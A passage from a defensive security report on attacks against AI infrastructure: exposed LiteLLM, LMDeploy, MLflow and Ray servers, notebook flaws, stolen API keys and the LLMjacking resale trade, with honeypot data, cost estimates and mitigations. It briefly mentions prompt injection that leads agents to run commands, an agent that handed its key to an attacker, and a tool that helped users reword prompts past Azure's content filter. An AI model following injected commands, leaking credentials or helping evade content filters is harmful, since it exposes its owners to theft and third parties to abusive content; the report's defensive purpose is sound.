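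These percentages are probably too pessimistic for any one firm because they are based on the time of the first attack on any decoy in a fleet. A particular company's server may be attacked days later or not at all. The times also measure different events. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the PraisonAI visitor was a scanner that listed the available agents to confirm the bypass but did not try to run them. Security companies also have more reason to publicize a fast attack than a slow one.

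The figures may be too optimistic in other respects. Sysdig set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the advisory appeared, so it could not have recorded any earlier attacks. Wiz also finds that attackers often work out the attack from the fix, which is visible in an open-source project's public code before anyone assigns a CVE. An update schedule based on advisories would not help against these attackers.

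Sysdig measured the time to the first LMDeploy attack from Tuesday 21 April, when the advisory reached GitHub's main listing. But LMDeploy's own repository had carried the advisory since the Saturday before, three and a half days ahead of the attack. Suppose the appliance firm ran LMDeploy and installed updates every Sunday at 02:00 UTC. If it followed only the main listing, it would have stayed vulnerable for almost four days after the first attack. If it had subscribed to the repository, it could have updated on 19 April, before the attack, provided the fixed version was already available. Subscribing is free, and a firm that runs only a handful of these programs can follow all of them.

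Waiting for official confirmation takes much longer. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* reports that the agency added the Starlette flaw and LiteLLM's CVE-2026-59822 on 2 September. That was 103 days after the Starlette flaw was disclosed and 56 days after NVD published the LiteLLM one. CISA listed the MLflow flaw faster, two days after its CVE record appeared, but gave federal agencies two weeks to update. SecurityWeek reports that the security company watchTowr saw attacks within hours of the CVE's assignment. A CISA listing is a good reason to check for an intrusion, but it comes too late to be the signal to start updating.

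### What the Wiz and Zenity honeypots recorded

Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, Ollama and other products for 90 days. Some attackers used LiteLLM's test feature to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their fake MCP server then answered the test correctly, so the connection appeared to succeed. The installer deleted its files, but the miner kept running in memory. Attackers also read LiteLLM's master key from the running program. Keeping the key off disk would not have stopped them, because LiteLLM needs it in memory to work. On several agent frameworks, Wiz also saw prompt injection designed to make an agent run a command.

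The evidence for attacks on CVE-2026-59822 is weaker. Wiz reports requests with made-up tokens, but the example it prints is a request for the gateway's list of models, while NVD places the flaw in the function that serves MCP tools. On its own, such a request could equally be an attempt to guess a weak key.

Zenity, which sells security products for agents, spread its decoys across several cloud providers and regions to help distinguish general scanning from targeted attacks. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* says the main difficulty in building decoys is deciding how much to let attackers do. Attackers can use an overly permissive decoy to harm other people, but an overly restricted one looks fake and attracts little of interest. The decoys recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Almost 3,000 of these tried to steal keys through LiteLLM's connection test, and they came from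 more than 20 addresses. Nearly 600 requests against CVE-2026-40217 came from only eight addresses over six weeks.

Zenity notes that this second group went from simple probes to trying to run system commands, and concludes that the attackers had a practised method. The progression does suggest more than a routine scan, but all eight addresses could belong to one attacker.

Attempted attacks on decoys cannot show how many real firms ran the same version, left it reachable and lost something as a result. Both companies sell defences against the attacks they describe and promote those products in their reports. That is a reason to be cautious about their choice of examples and their general claims, but less so about specific observations such as the fake MCP server.

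Some evidence comes from outside the decoys. CISA lists several of the flaws as exploited, although it may have relied partly on reports like these. Wiz says other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to the combined LiteLLM and Starlette attack, and Microsoft has described three intrusions at real organisations. None of this is enough to estimate how common such breaches are.

### Emergency updates and stopgaps

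Only an update removes the flaw itself. A firm should be able to install one within hours, including at weekends, on any server that strangers can reach. That requires someone on call, a recorded list of versions and a quick way back to the old version if something breaks. Dholakia and Jaffer warn, for example, that after the LiteLLM update, existing MCP servers that start with an unlisted program will no longer run. A short test with the firm's own configuration should catch this.

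Patching quickly carries another risk, because an update may itself have been tampered with. Attackers have already published a tampered LiteLLM package. The firm can quickly install only the releases that fix a confirmed security flaw, and let ordinary releases wait.

A firm that cannot install the update at once needs a stopgap. The fixed versions below come from NVD, MITRE, OSTIF and Sysdig. Horizon3.ai, OSTIF and Sysdig recommend the stopgaps for the second, third and fifth flaws, and the other two stopgaps follow from how the flaws work.

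| Flaw | Fixed in | If the update has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | 1.84.0 | Block outside access to the gateway's MCP functions |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | 1.83.7 | Block both MCP test functions |
| Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 | 1.0.1 | Use a proxy that rejects malformed Host headers |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | 3.15.0 | Move the server to a private network |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 0.12.3 | Remove image addresses from requests, or turn off image models |

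### Taking management functions off the internet

For most firms, moving management functions to a private network will give the most protection for the effort. It also works against unpublished flaws and gives the firm time to test an update. MLflow's server and the workflow editors in tools such as Langflow are mainly for staff, who can reach them through a VPN. The appliance firm's gateway serves only its own support application, so nothing on the internet needs to connect to it.

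A gateway that outside customers use is harder to hide, because its management functions often share an address with the model functions. A proxy in front of the gateway can pass on requests for the paths customers need and block the rest. OSTIF says the common proxies nginx and Apache reject the malformed headers behind the Starlette flaw by default, but it advises checking the actual configuration. The Starlette case also shows that path rules can fail when two programs read the same request differently, so the firm should test each blocked function through the proxy.

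A private address does not prevent every attack. LMDeploy's flaw was in the ordinary function for asking about an image. If the support application accepts links to photographs of broken appliances and passes them to LMDeploy, a customer can exploit the flaw without connecting to the inference server. To prevent this, the application would have to download the images itself, with its own checks, or accept only uploaded files. Anyone with a valid key and network access, such as a contractor, could also still have used LiteLLM's test feature.

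### Disabling features and restricting outbound traffic

Turning off unused features takes little effort and has little effect on anyone's work. The LiteLLM and MLflow attacks described above used functions for testing a connection or a configuration, which a production server rarely needs once it is running. However, administrators often do not know these functions exist, and an update can add or restore them. The firm should review the available functions after each major update and turn off those it does not need, or block them at the proxy if the product has no setting to disable them.

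Outbound restrictions limit what an attacker can do after finding a flaw. Sysdig recommends that an inference server reach only its model storage and its logging service. A gateway also needs to reach the model providers and any outside MCP servers. These rules would have blocked the miner's download on Wiz's decoys and the calls that sent LiteLLM's keys to attackers' servers. Every new provider or tool needs an entry, so the rules take some work to maintain, and staff under pressure may allow all outbound connections instead.

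The rules also leave gaps. They do not stop a stranger from using an open model or from using MCP tools through a broken login. Attackers on Wiz's decoys got the output of their commands back without a new outbound connection by hiding it in the description of a fake tool.

Ordinary outbound rules do not cover the metadata service or other programs on the same machine. IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, requires a program to get a session token first, using a different type of request. The LMDeploy flaw let an attacker choose only the address of a request, so the attacker could not use it to get a token. Sysdig considers requiring IMDSv2 the most cost-effective defence against this kind of flaw. Databases on the same machine still need their own passwords.

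None of these measures removes an attacker who got in before the firm applied them. If a vulnerable server was reachable from the internet after the flaw was disclosed, the firm should treat it like an inference server left open, and also look for unexpected programs and outbound connections. For a gateway, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) advises extending the review to every connected service. If the firm replaced the keys before installing the update, an attacker who still had access would get the new ones too.

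## Protecting API keys and accounts

An attacker who has copied a key out of a gateway no longer needs the gateway, because the key usually works from any computer. The provider treats whoever holds the key as the customer, so the attacker doesn't need a password or a software flaw either. Keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses, are random strings of 52 letters and digits, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against an alleged ring of key thieves. Such strings are very hard to guess.

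Web accounts have a similar weakness. After an employee logs in, the site gives the browser a session token so the employee does not have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can often open the account without the password or the second login step.

The harm from a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to. A model provider's key mainly gives access to models, though it may also reach uploaded files and fine-tuning functions. A cloud access key can reach much more. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intruder who found Amazon cloud keys in a public storage folder of documents for a company's AI models and gained full control of the cloud account in under ten minutes. The Cloud Security Alliance dates the attack to November 2025 and says it included LLMjacking.

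### Where keys leak

Developers often paste a key into their code to get it working, then publish the code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 keys and other secrets for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The company also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, where people tend to copy an example and fill in their own key. Keys can also leak through notebooks, which save code together with its output. If someone prints a key during a test, it stays in the saved file until someone clears the output.

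Apps can leak keys even when the source code contains none. Build tools often copy settings, including keys, into the finished package, and anyone who has the package can search it. This applies to phone apps and to the scripts a website sends to every visitor's browser. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services (*Keys on Doormats*, 2026). Of the exposures in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles assembled by build tools, so a scan of the source code could have missed them. A safer design keeps the key on the company's server and has the app send its requests there.

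Keys also spread inside companies. An error log that records whole requests also records the keys in them, so everyone who can read the log can use those keys. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it studied began outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

Agents are a newer source of leaked keys. In March, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran agents on a personal cloud server (METR, 2026). The researcher had put the server's web page behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written app silently turned the login off. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for its key. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents, on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Some of these could be examples or invented.

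Infostealers, malware that copies passwords, browser sessions and key files from infected computers, collect credentials in bulk. Okta, which sells login software, examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines after a seller gave the data away on Telegram in August 2026. It found 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Sessions were much more common. The data included 561 Anthropic login tokens from 404 machines, and 164 of those tokens had not reached their expiry date. Okta's conclusion that most machines held AI-related tokens is less informative, because it counts ordinary Google logins. The user of one machine had downloaded a tampered game, which suggests how a work account could leak from a home computer.

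Some strangers get access without obtaining a secret key. A gateway may still accept its default master key, as some of the LiteLLM servers in Wiz's scan did, or a proxy may add the owner's key to every request it receives. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reports that many visitors asked honeypots the title question to find models that would answer. It also points to news reports of attackers looking for misconfigured proxies to paid models. An administrator should replace the default key before connecting a gateway to a network.

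### How many leaked keys still work

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that totals like GitGuardian's depend on what the detectors recognise and how the company handles duplicates, and that finding a key does not show that it worked. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services in 2025, so some of the 81% growth may come from better detection. Its growth figures for individual providers are even less reliable. The report says leaks of Brave Search keys rose by 1,255%, while the company's own article about the report gives 135%.

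In the website study, Demir and colleagues found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, and their tests showed that 181 of them (about 18%) still worked. Most of the others were probably real keys that their owners had already cancelled. GitGuardian gives a much higher figure for secrets of all kinds. Of those that worked when it found them in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. The two percentages are compatible because GitGuardian started with secrets it knew to be valid, while the website study started with everything that looked like a key.

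### Why deleting a key does not revoke it

Deleting an API key from a file makes it harder to find but doesn't stop it working, because the provider only checks the key against its own list of valid keys. Git, the system most developers use to track changes, also keeps the earlier version of the file, and other people may have copied the project. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "zombie leaks" for secrets that stay valid after the owner deletes the repository or makes it private.

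Many website owners remove exposed keys from their pages without revoking them, so the keys still work. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of affected sites and then checked the sites every day. After two weeks, the number of exposed credentials on the pages had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. OpenAI keys were among those that owners often removed without revoking. Six months later, the number of exposures had risen again, probably because owners had republished old keys by accident.

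Firms delay revoking keys partly because they fear an outage, according to GitGuardian. If several programs share a key, revoking it stops all of them. A firm can avoid this by creating a new key, moving each program to it and then revoking the old one. If a thief is already using the key, the firm should revoke it first and accept the outage.

Revoking one key may not be enough, because an intruder can create other ways back in. METR's attacker added a login key to the researcher's server. Similar attacks are possible on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using models from several developers. tl;dr sec summarises research by the security company BeyondTrust on attacks that create new access keys for the user accounts behind Bedrock API keys. An administrator who revokes a Bedrock key should also look for unfamiliar keys on the account behind it.

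### How soon thieves try a stolen key

Researchers have planted keys to see how quickly attackers use them. In a 2024 test by the security company Permiso, attackers tried an Amazon key from a public GitHub file "within minutes", SC Media reports. Heavy use began only about 40 days later, when the account received more than 75,000 prompts. A leaked key can therefore be dangerous even if it sees little use in the first week. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar test in early 2025, in which the first attempt came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest.

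More recent tests found much shorter times. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that most Amazon keys that attackers took from a decoy AI system were in use within 90 seconds. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) reports that six cloud machines stole 53 decoy credentials in six days, and that their operator tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of its theft.

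The earlier tests measured the time from the leak, including the time attackers needed to find the key, while the later ones started when an attacker took it, so these results don't show that attackers went from minutes to seconds in a year. All four tests used Amazon credentials, and attackers may take longer to try keys for other providers. Even at the slower speeds, a firm can't rely on a person to read a warning and revoke the key before an attacker first tries it.

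### From the first LLMjacking report to Storm-2139

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) explains how the attackers in Sysdig's Laravel case prepared to resell access. They tested stolen accounts with deliberately faulty requests. The type of error showed whether an account could use a model, so no prompt had to run. The attackers also checked whether the account logged its prompts. Their proxy appears to have been OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that can share many accounts among many users without showing them the keys. According to its documentation, the program will not use Amazon keys that have prompt logging turned on. Turning on prompt logging might therefore deter some resellers, and it would also help an investigator.

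Hijacking soon increased. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports a tenfold rise in model requests in July 2024. That month, Microsoft discovered someone using its customers' keys to make images its rules prohibit.

Microsoft calls the group behind this Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says its members scraped exposed credentials from public sources. But the complaint says that Microsoft does not know exactly how they obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

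According to the complaint, the group used two programs. One, called de3u, gave users a simple page for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model. The other, a proxy of the kind Sysdig had seen, forwarded each request to Azure with a stolen key and returned the image, so users did not have to write any code. De3u also tried to stop Azure from rewording requests, and told users when the content filter had refused one. This helped them find wording the filter would accept. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images, and that users often made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

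Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the case in January, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Other people posted the lawyers' personal details online.

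In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The amended complaint accuses the group of offenses including computer fraud and racketeering. Microsoft also said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. Its list of past operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, runs to June 2026 and records the seizure but no arrest or judgment in this case, though it mentions arrests and prison sentences in others. The seizure removed one supplier but could not cancel keys that other sellers held.

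### The resale trade in 2026

Sellers now offer stolen sessions as well as stolen API keys. Okta describes vendors who give away some infostealer data to attract subscribers, and software that searches the data for accounts with AI services. At least one vendor specialises in AI sessions. Buyers load a stolen session into a modified browser and can choose a network address that makes the login look ordinary. Okta attributes the demand to the rising price of AI services. Okta has a commercial interest in this threat because it sells a product that detects stolen sessions, but it includes screenshots of the tools it describes.

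Okta's earlier research covered sellers who obtained discounted access through fake sign-ups rather than stolen keys. This breaks the providers' terms but does not take over anyone's account. Some of these sellers have professional-looking websites, so a buyer may not realise that anything is wrong.

Victims can lose large sums. Okta mentions one organisation that lost nearly $1 million and a software architect who received a $25,000 bill. Some providers now log out affected users and remove their saved payment cards to limit the damage. Attackers may also want models that the public cannot buy. In May 2026 METR learned that hackers who seemed to be after money had targeted it, possibly to reach unreleased models. They tried stolen passwords, scanned new services and tried to phish staff, but METR found no sign that they reached private data.

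### What a stolen key can cost

The loss from a stolen API key is the requests per hour, times the tokens per request, times the price per token, times the hours until someone stops the thief. Providers measure and charge for text in tokens, which are word fragments.

Suppose someone steals a key from the appliance firm and resells access to it. The buyers send 2,000 requests an hour, each using 5,000 tokens. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, the 10 million tokens they use each hour cost the firm $100. Suppose also that the firm had set a monthly spending cap of $2,000, and that $800 of it remained when the theft began.

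| Time until someone notices | Loss without a cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $100 |
| 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning | $6,000 | $800 |
| 30 days | $72,000 | Up to $2,800 |

The last figure assumes that the cap resets during the theft and gives the thief another $2,000 to spend. The table doesn't show that the cap also cuts off the firm's own support agent from the model after about eight hours. Customers with difficult questions then get no answer until someone replaces the key and raises the cap.

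Brucato used the same calculation to estimate that the attackers in the 2024 case could have spent at most $46,080 a day. This assumes they used Claude 2 at full capacity in four cloud regions, at the prices and limits of the time.

METR's loss was real, although the model developer had given it the credits for free. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, or nearly $1,200 an hour. At that rate, the weekend in the example would have cost about $71,000. METR did not notice sooner because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors, and because it received no bill for the free credits. It also could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

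### Choosing defences

A spending cap is a good first step because it limits the loss however the key leaked. The firm should check whether the provider's setting blocks requests or only sends a warning. It should also give each team and program its own key and cap. That way, a thief who steals a developer's test key can't use up the support agent's budget, and the bill shows which key leaked. A cap far above normal use gives little protection, but one set too low will stop the service on a busy day.

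Restricting a key to certain network addresses can prevent most outside use. This suits the appliance firm, since only its gateway needs to call the model providers. The restriction fails if the attacker controls the gateway, because the requests then come from an approved address, or if the firm approves a cloud provider's whole address range, because the attacker can rent a machine in that range. Developers who work from home or while travelling are harder to cover, so the firm could require them to connect through a VPN with a fixed address.

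Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The program proves its identity to a login service and receives a token that soon expires. If the token lasts an hour, the thief in the example can spend only $100 before needing another. Microsoft advises customers to use its login service instead of keys for production systems. The program still needs a lasting way to get new tokens, such as a refresh token or a workload identity, and an attacker who gains control of it can keep getting new tokens.

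Rotation, which means replacing keys on a schedule, is a weaker version of the same idea. If the firm in the example replaces its key every 30 days and nobody notices a theft, the thief will have the key for 15 days on average and spend $36,000. Rotation also does little good if the new key goes into the same public file or onto the same infected computer. Its main benefit may be that a firm that often replaces keys will know how to do it in an emergency.

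A secret store keeps keys in one protected place and supplies them to programs as needed. This keeps keys out of code and makes them easier to replace, but it also makes the store a valuable target. In June 2024 the model hub Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained access to secrets on Spaces, its service for hosting AI apps, and advised affected users to replace them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that the disclosure does not mean the intruder took or used every secret.

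A secrets store can't protect a key once a program has retrieved it. An agent that can read its own key may reveal it, as METR's agent did. A separate program should therefore add the key to outgoing requests, so that the model never sees it. An attacker who misleads the agent could still make it send requests, but could not steal the key and use it elsewhere.

Leak scanning catches mistakes that the other measures don't prevent. Scanning before publication is best, since attackers may find a public key within minutes. GitHub blocks many recognisable keys when a developer tries to publish them, but GitGuardian says this protection is slower to cover new providers. As an example, GitGuardian cites the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in 2025. The firm should also scan its finished apps, websites, and chat and ticket systems.

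Scans by outsiders are a less reliable protection. Amazon told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that it automatically alerts customers when it finds their keys online. But Amazon and Microsoft still require researchers who find exposed keys to report them by email, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*.

Passkeys and other strong logins on staff accounts make stolen passwords less useful, but they do not stop a thief with a stolen session. A newer method ties the session to one device, so a copy will not work elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website must also add support. Until the services a firm uses have done so, an employee with an infected computer should use a clean computer to sign out of every session, change the passwords and revoke any API keys stored on the infected one.

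## Securing GPU hosts, containers and notebooks

An attacker who can run code on a GPU host may not need to steal a key, because cloud providers automatically give permissions to programs on a rented machine. Some ways onto a host have nothing to do with AI, such as a remote login that anyone on the internet can try. Others come from tools built to run people's code, including notebooks, cluster dashboards and shared GPU services that accept customers' containers.

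### Workload identity and the metadata service

A program on a rented machine often needs other cloud services, for example to download model weights from storage. With workload identity, the owner attaches a role, which is a set of permissions, to the machine. The program then gets temporary credentials for that role from the cloud's internal metadata service, so the owner doesn't have to save an access key on the machine, where it could leak. Amazon calls this arrangement an instance profile, and Microsoft calls its version a managed identity.

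The metadata service requires no password, so an intruder's program on the machine can get the same credentials as the inference server. The intruder can often use them from another computer until they expire, and can request new ones for as long as the program keeps running. Amazon's IMDSv2 helps against server-side request forgery but does not prevent this, because the program can also get the required session token.

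The damage therefore depends on what the role permits. The appliance firm's inference server only has to read the folder with the fine-tuned model and write to a log. If the role permits nothing else, an intruder can copy the model but can't read customers' conversations. If an administrator saved time by giving the host access to the whole storage account, the intruder can also read the conversations and may be able to change next month's training data.

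A role that can create machines is also risky. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes attackers who began using stolen account credentials in November 2025 to mine cryptocurrency in customers' accounts. According to TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials*, they started large groups of machines, including powerful GPU machines, and turned on a setting that made them harder to shut down. An intruder with a workload identity that can create machines could do the same without stealing an account key.

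### The Darktrace case of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining on a customer's Amazon machine named LiteLLM-Proxy. The machine appeared to be a model gateway, and its role gave it access to Amazon Bedrock. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reprints Darktrace's account.

The machine accepted connections from any address over SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. Darktrace saw many short connections, mostly from one address, which suggested that someone was guessing passwords. The machine then downloaded a 3.42 MB file from a server that apparently hosted XMRig, a common mining program. A few minutes later it began connecting repeatedly to a mining pool, a service that shares mining work among many computers.

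Darktrace had network records but no logs from the machine itself, so it could not confirm that anyone had logged in over SSH. The attackers may instead have got in through LiteLLM. On Wiz's decoys, attackers used LiteLLM's test feature to install a miner that came from the same IP address as the miner in Darktrace's case. Darktrace found no evidence of an attack through a published LiteLLM flaw, but it would have had trouble finding any without the machine's logs. The shared address may mean that the same people carried out both attacks, but they could have got in a different way each time. An owner with this little evidence would have to both close SSH and update LiteLLM.

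On 13 June, Darktrace noticed unusual activity in another of the customer's accounts. Someone at an IP address in Vietnam used a long-term access key to check the account's email-sending limit, a request the account had not made for at least three months. The user also tried and failed to list and run Bedrock models, and tried to create an account with a meaningless name.

An intruder might have found this key on the gateway, but Darktrace says it has too little evidence to link the two events. The metadata service issues only temporary credentials, so the long-term key must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a file on the gateway or a different computer. Anyone who controlled the gateway could also have used its role to reach Bedrock without the second account.

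Sean Malone of the security company BeyondTrust says in SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) that such intrusions have been familiar since at least 2018. He thinks the gateway matters only because an intruder can reach so much from it. SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* reports that Darktrace recommends similarly familiar defenses, including keeping SSH off the public internet, narrowing the gateway's permissions and using fewer long-term keys.

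A firm can allow SSH only through its VPN and accept login keys instead of passwords, which makes guessing a login impractical. Engineers then need another way in when the VPN fails, such as the cloud provider's console, which also needs a strong login.

### Credentials that left in 86 seconds

Sharma and Sedai (2026), in *Breached in 86 seconds*, reconstruct an intrusion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The victim used Kubernetes, which runs containers in small groups called pods across a cluster of machines. A malicious package arrived in a pod that ran a model, and 86 seconds later credentials left the cluster. Once the package ran inside the pod, it could request credentials just as the legitimate program could, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a known vulnerability (CVE) or escape the container.

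Neither the package installation nor the call to the metadata service stood out in the records, because AI containers often install packages when they start and many have good reasons to call the service. Sharma and Sedai, security researchers at Microsoft, found that an attacker's calls use the same address and headers as legitimate ones. They add that a single pod can hold credentials for the cluster's internal functions, build systems, model stores and Azure itself. An attacker would ordinarily have to break into several systems to collect all of these.

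Their account leaves out the victim's name and what the attacker did with the credentials. It also has no figures from other intrusions, so 86 seconds could be unusually fast. As with stolen keys, a person is unlikely to respond in time, so the firm has to narrow the pod's permissions before an attack. It can also install all packages when it builds the container image, so that any later installation is suspicious, though developers then have to rebuild the image to add a package.

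Sharma and Sedai also report that 51% of the workload identities Microsoft observed in production were inactive. Removing these takes little work and does not affect running programs. A firm should disable each one for a while before deleting it, in case a yearly job depends on it.

A privileged container has nearly all the rights of the host, so an intruder inside one hardly needs to escape it. Components that install GPU drivers often need those rights, but an ordinary inference server usually doesn't, because NVIDIA provides software that lets an unprivileged container use a GPU. The claim that GPU machines run privileged containers out of "architectural necessity" is therefore too broad.

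### Notebooks

A notebook is a web page where people write code and run it on the machine behind the page. Anyone who can open it without logging in has remote code execution, even if the software has no flaw. Jupyter, the best-known notebook program, now requires a token by default, according to Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*. An open Jupyter notebook is probably an old installation or one where somebody turned the login off. Attackers look for open notebooks, and *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes a campaign that used them to install cryptocurrency miners on Windows and Linux.

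Turning on the login is not always enough. Marimo, another notebook program, includes a terminal for running commands on the machine. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the maintainers as saying that the terminal's connection lacked the login check that other connections had. Anyone who could reach the notebook could therefore run commands without logging in. This flaw, CVE-2026-39987, affected versions up to 0.20.4, and version 0.23.0 fixes it. Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987*, reports that the first attack on Sysdig's decoys came 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure, and that the attacker took credentials in under three minutes.

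Staff often open notebooks to the internet to work from home or show a colleague a result. A VPN or an SSH tunnel allows both but adds a step. The firm can also run notebooks on separate machines, with a role that can read only a copy of the data. Experiments then cannot use live data directly, which some researchers will find annoying.

### Ray clusters and the dispute over the missing login

Ray is open-source software that spreads Python programs across many machines, and companies use it to train and run large models. Its Jobs API runs code that users submit. Until late 2025, Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could connect to its dashboard could run code on the cluster.

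Researchers reported five flaws in Ray to its developer, Anyscale, in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, the missing login (CVE-2023-48022). The official record, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, includes the company's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray's documentation restricts it to strictly controlled networks. Anyscale also argued that Ray is meant to run code. It acknowledged that Ray should eventually have a login, but said adding one would be complex and could break existing programs.

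The case against this position is that many people deployed Ray in ways the warning advised against, sometimes because they were following instructions. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that ready-made deployment templates made the dashboard listen on every network address, and that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged users to expose it. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know about the Jobs API. Many scanners also skip disputed CVEs, so users who relied on those scanners got no warning.

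Both sides agreed about what the software did but disagreed about whether to call it a flaw or a design choice. Calling it a flaw would have alerted more users, although they had no fixed version to install. The other label put the responsibility on whoever set up the network, often a machine learning engineer with little security training. Anyscale's warning in the documentation was accurate, but it was weak protection for a feature that lets strangers run code.

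In 2024 Oligo found that attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters, many with several machines, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Most of the clusters ran cryptocurrency miners or gave the attackers a remote command line. The clusters also held database passwords, SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. With a Hugging Face token, an attacker could have replaced a company's published model and reached the people who downloaded it.

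Oligo says the attacks had gone on for at least seven months, but this is less certain. The first miner it noticed dated from February 2024. Oligo inferred the earlier start because an IP address linked to the miner had accepted connections on the relevant port since September 2023. The attackers may have been running a server by then without having broken into any clusters.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave of attacks in 2025, in which attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run malware on every machine in a cluster. The malware took only about 60% of the processing power and hid its GPU use, so Ray's dashboard showed 0%. Infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes from a project on the code-hosting site GitLab. After GitLab removed the project on 5 November, the attackers moved to GitHub within days. When their GitHub project disappeared on 17 November,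 they opened another the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. That count includes honeypots, and they say only that attackers had compromised some of the servers, so it isn't the number of victims. The growth is also hard to judge, because they put the earlier total at a few thousand but describe the increase as tenfold in a chart caption, which would imply an earlier total of over 20,000.

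Three days after their report, Saglam's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025) announced a built-in login for Ray. In version 2.52.0, it was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats this default as a flaw and scores it 9.3 out of 10. The flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2025-34351, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE Program withdrew it on the grounds that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the entry conflicted with the 2023 one.

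Ray's developers have since moved towards their critics' position. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on the login by default for single-machine clusters. But if someone starts such a cluster by hand without a token, it still runs without a login and only logs a warning. From version 2.61, Ray requires a token on every cluster unless the owner opts out.

Every machine in the cluster and every user's computer needs a copy of the same token, which never expires. If the token leaks from one laptop, the cluster's owner has to restart the cluster with a new token and distribute it. Without encryption, anyone who can read the network traffic can copy the token. The token can therefore add to the protection of a private network but can't replace it.

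Before version 2.52.0, a malicious web page or advertisement could use a developer's browser to run code on a Ray installation, even one that was not on the internet, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025). The attack used DNS rebinding, as with older versions of Ollama. CISA listed the flaw as exploited in August 2026, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Developers' laptops therefore need the Ray update as much as servers do.

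### Escaping from a container on a shared GPU host

Some GPU services run containers from several customers on one machine. Anyone who opens an account can start a container there, so an attacker can run code without breaking in. The attacker then tries to get from the container to the host, and from there to other customers' models and data.

Containers on a machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system. To use a GPU, they also need software on the host, usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. While preparing a container, the toolkit runs partly with root privileges on the host and handles files and settings that the container's author chose. A mistake in handling them can give the author control of the host.

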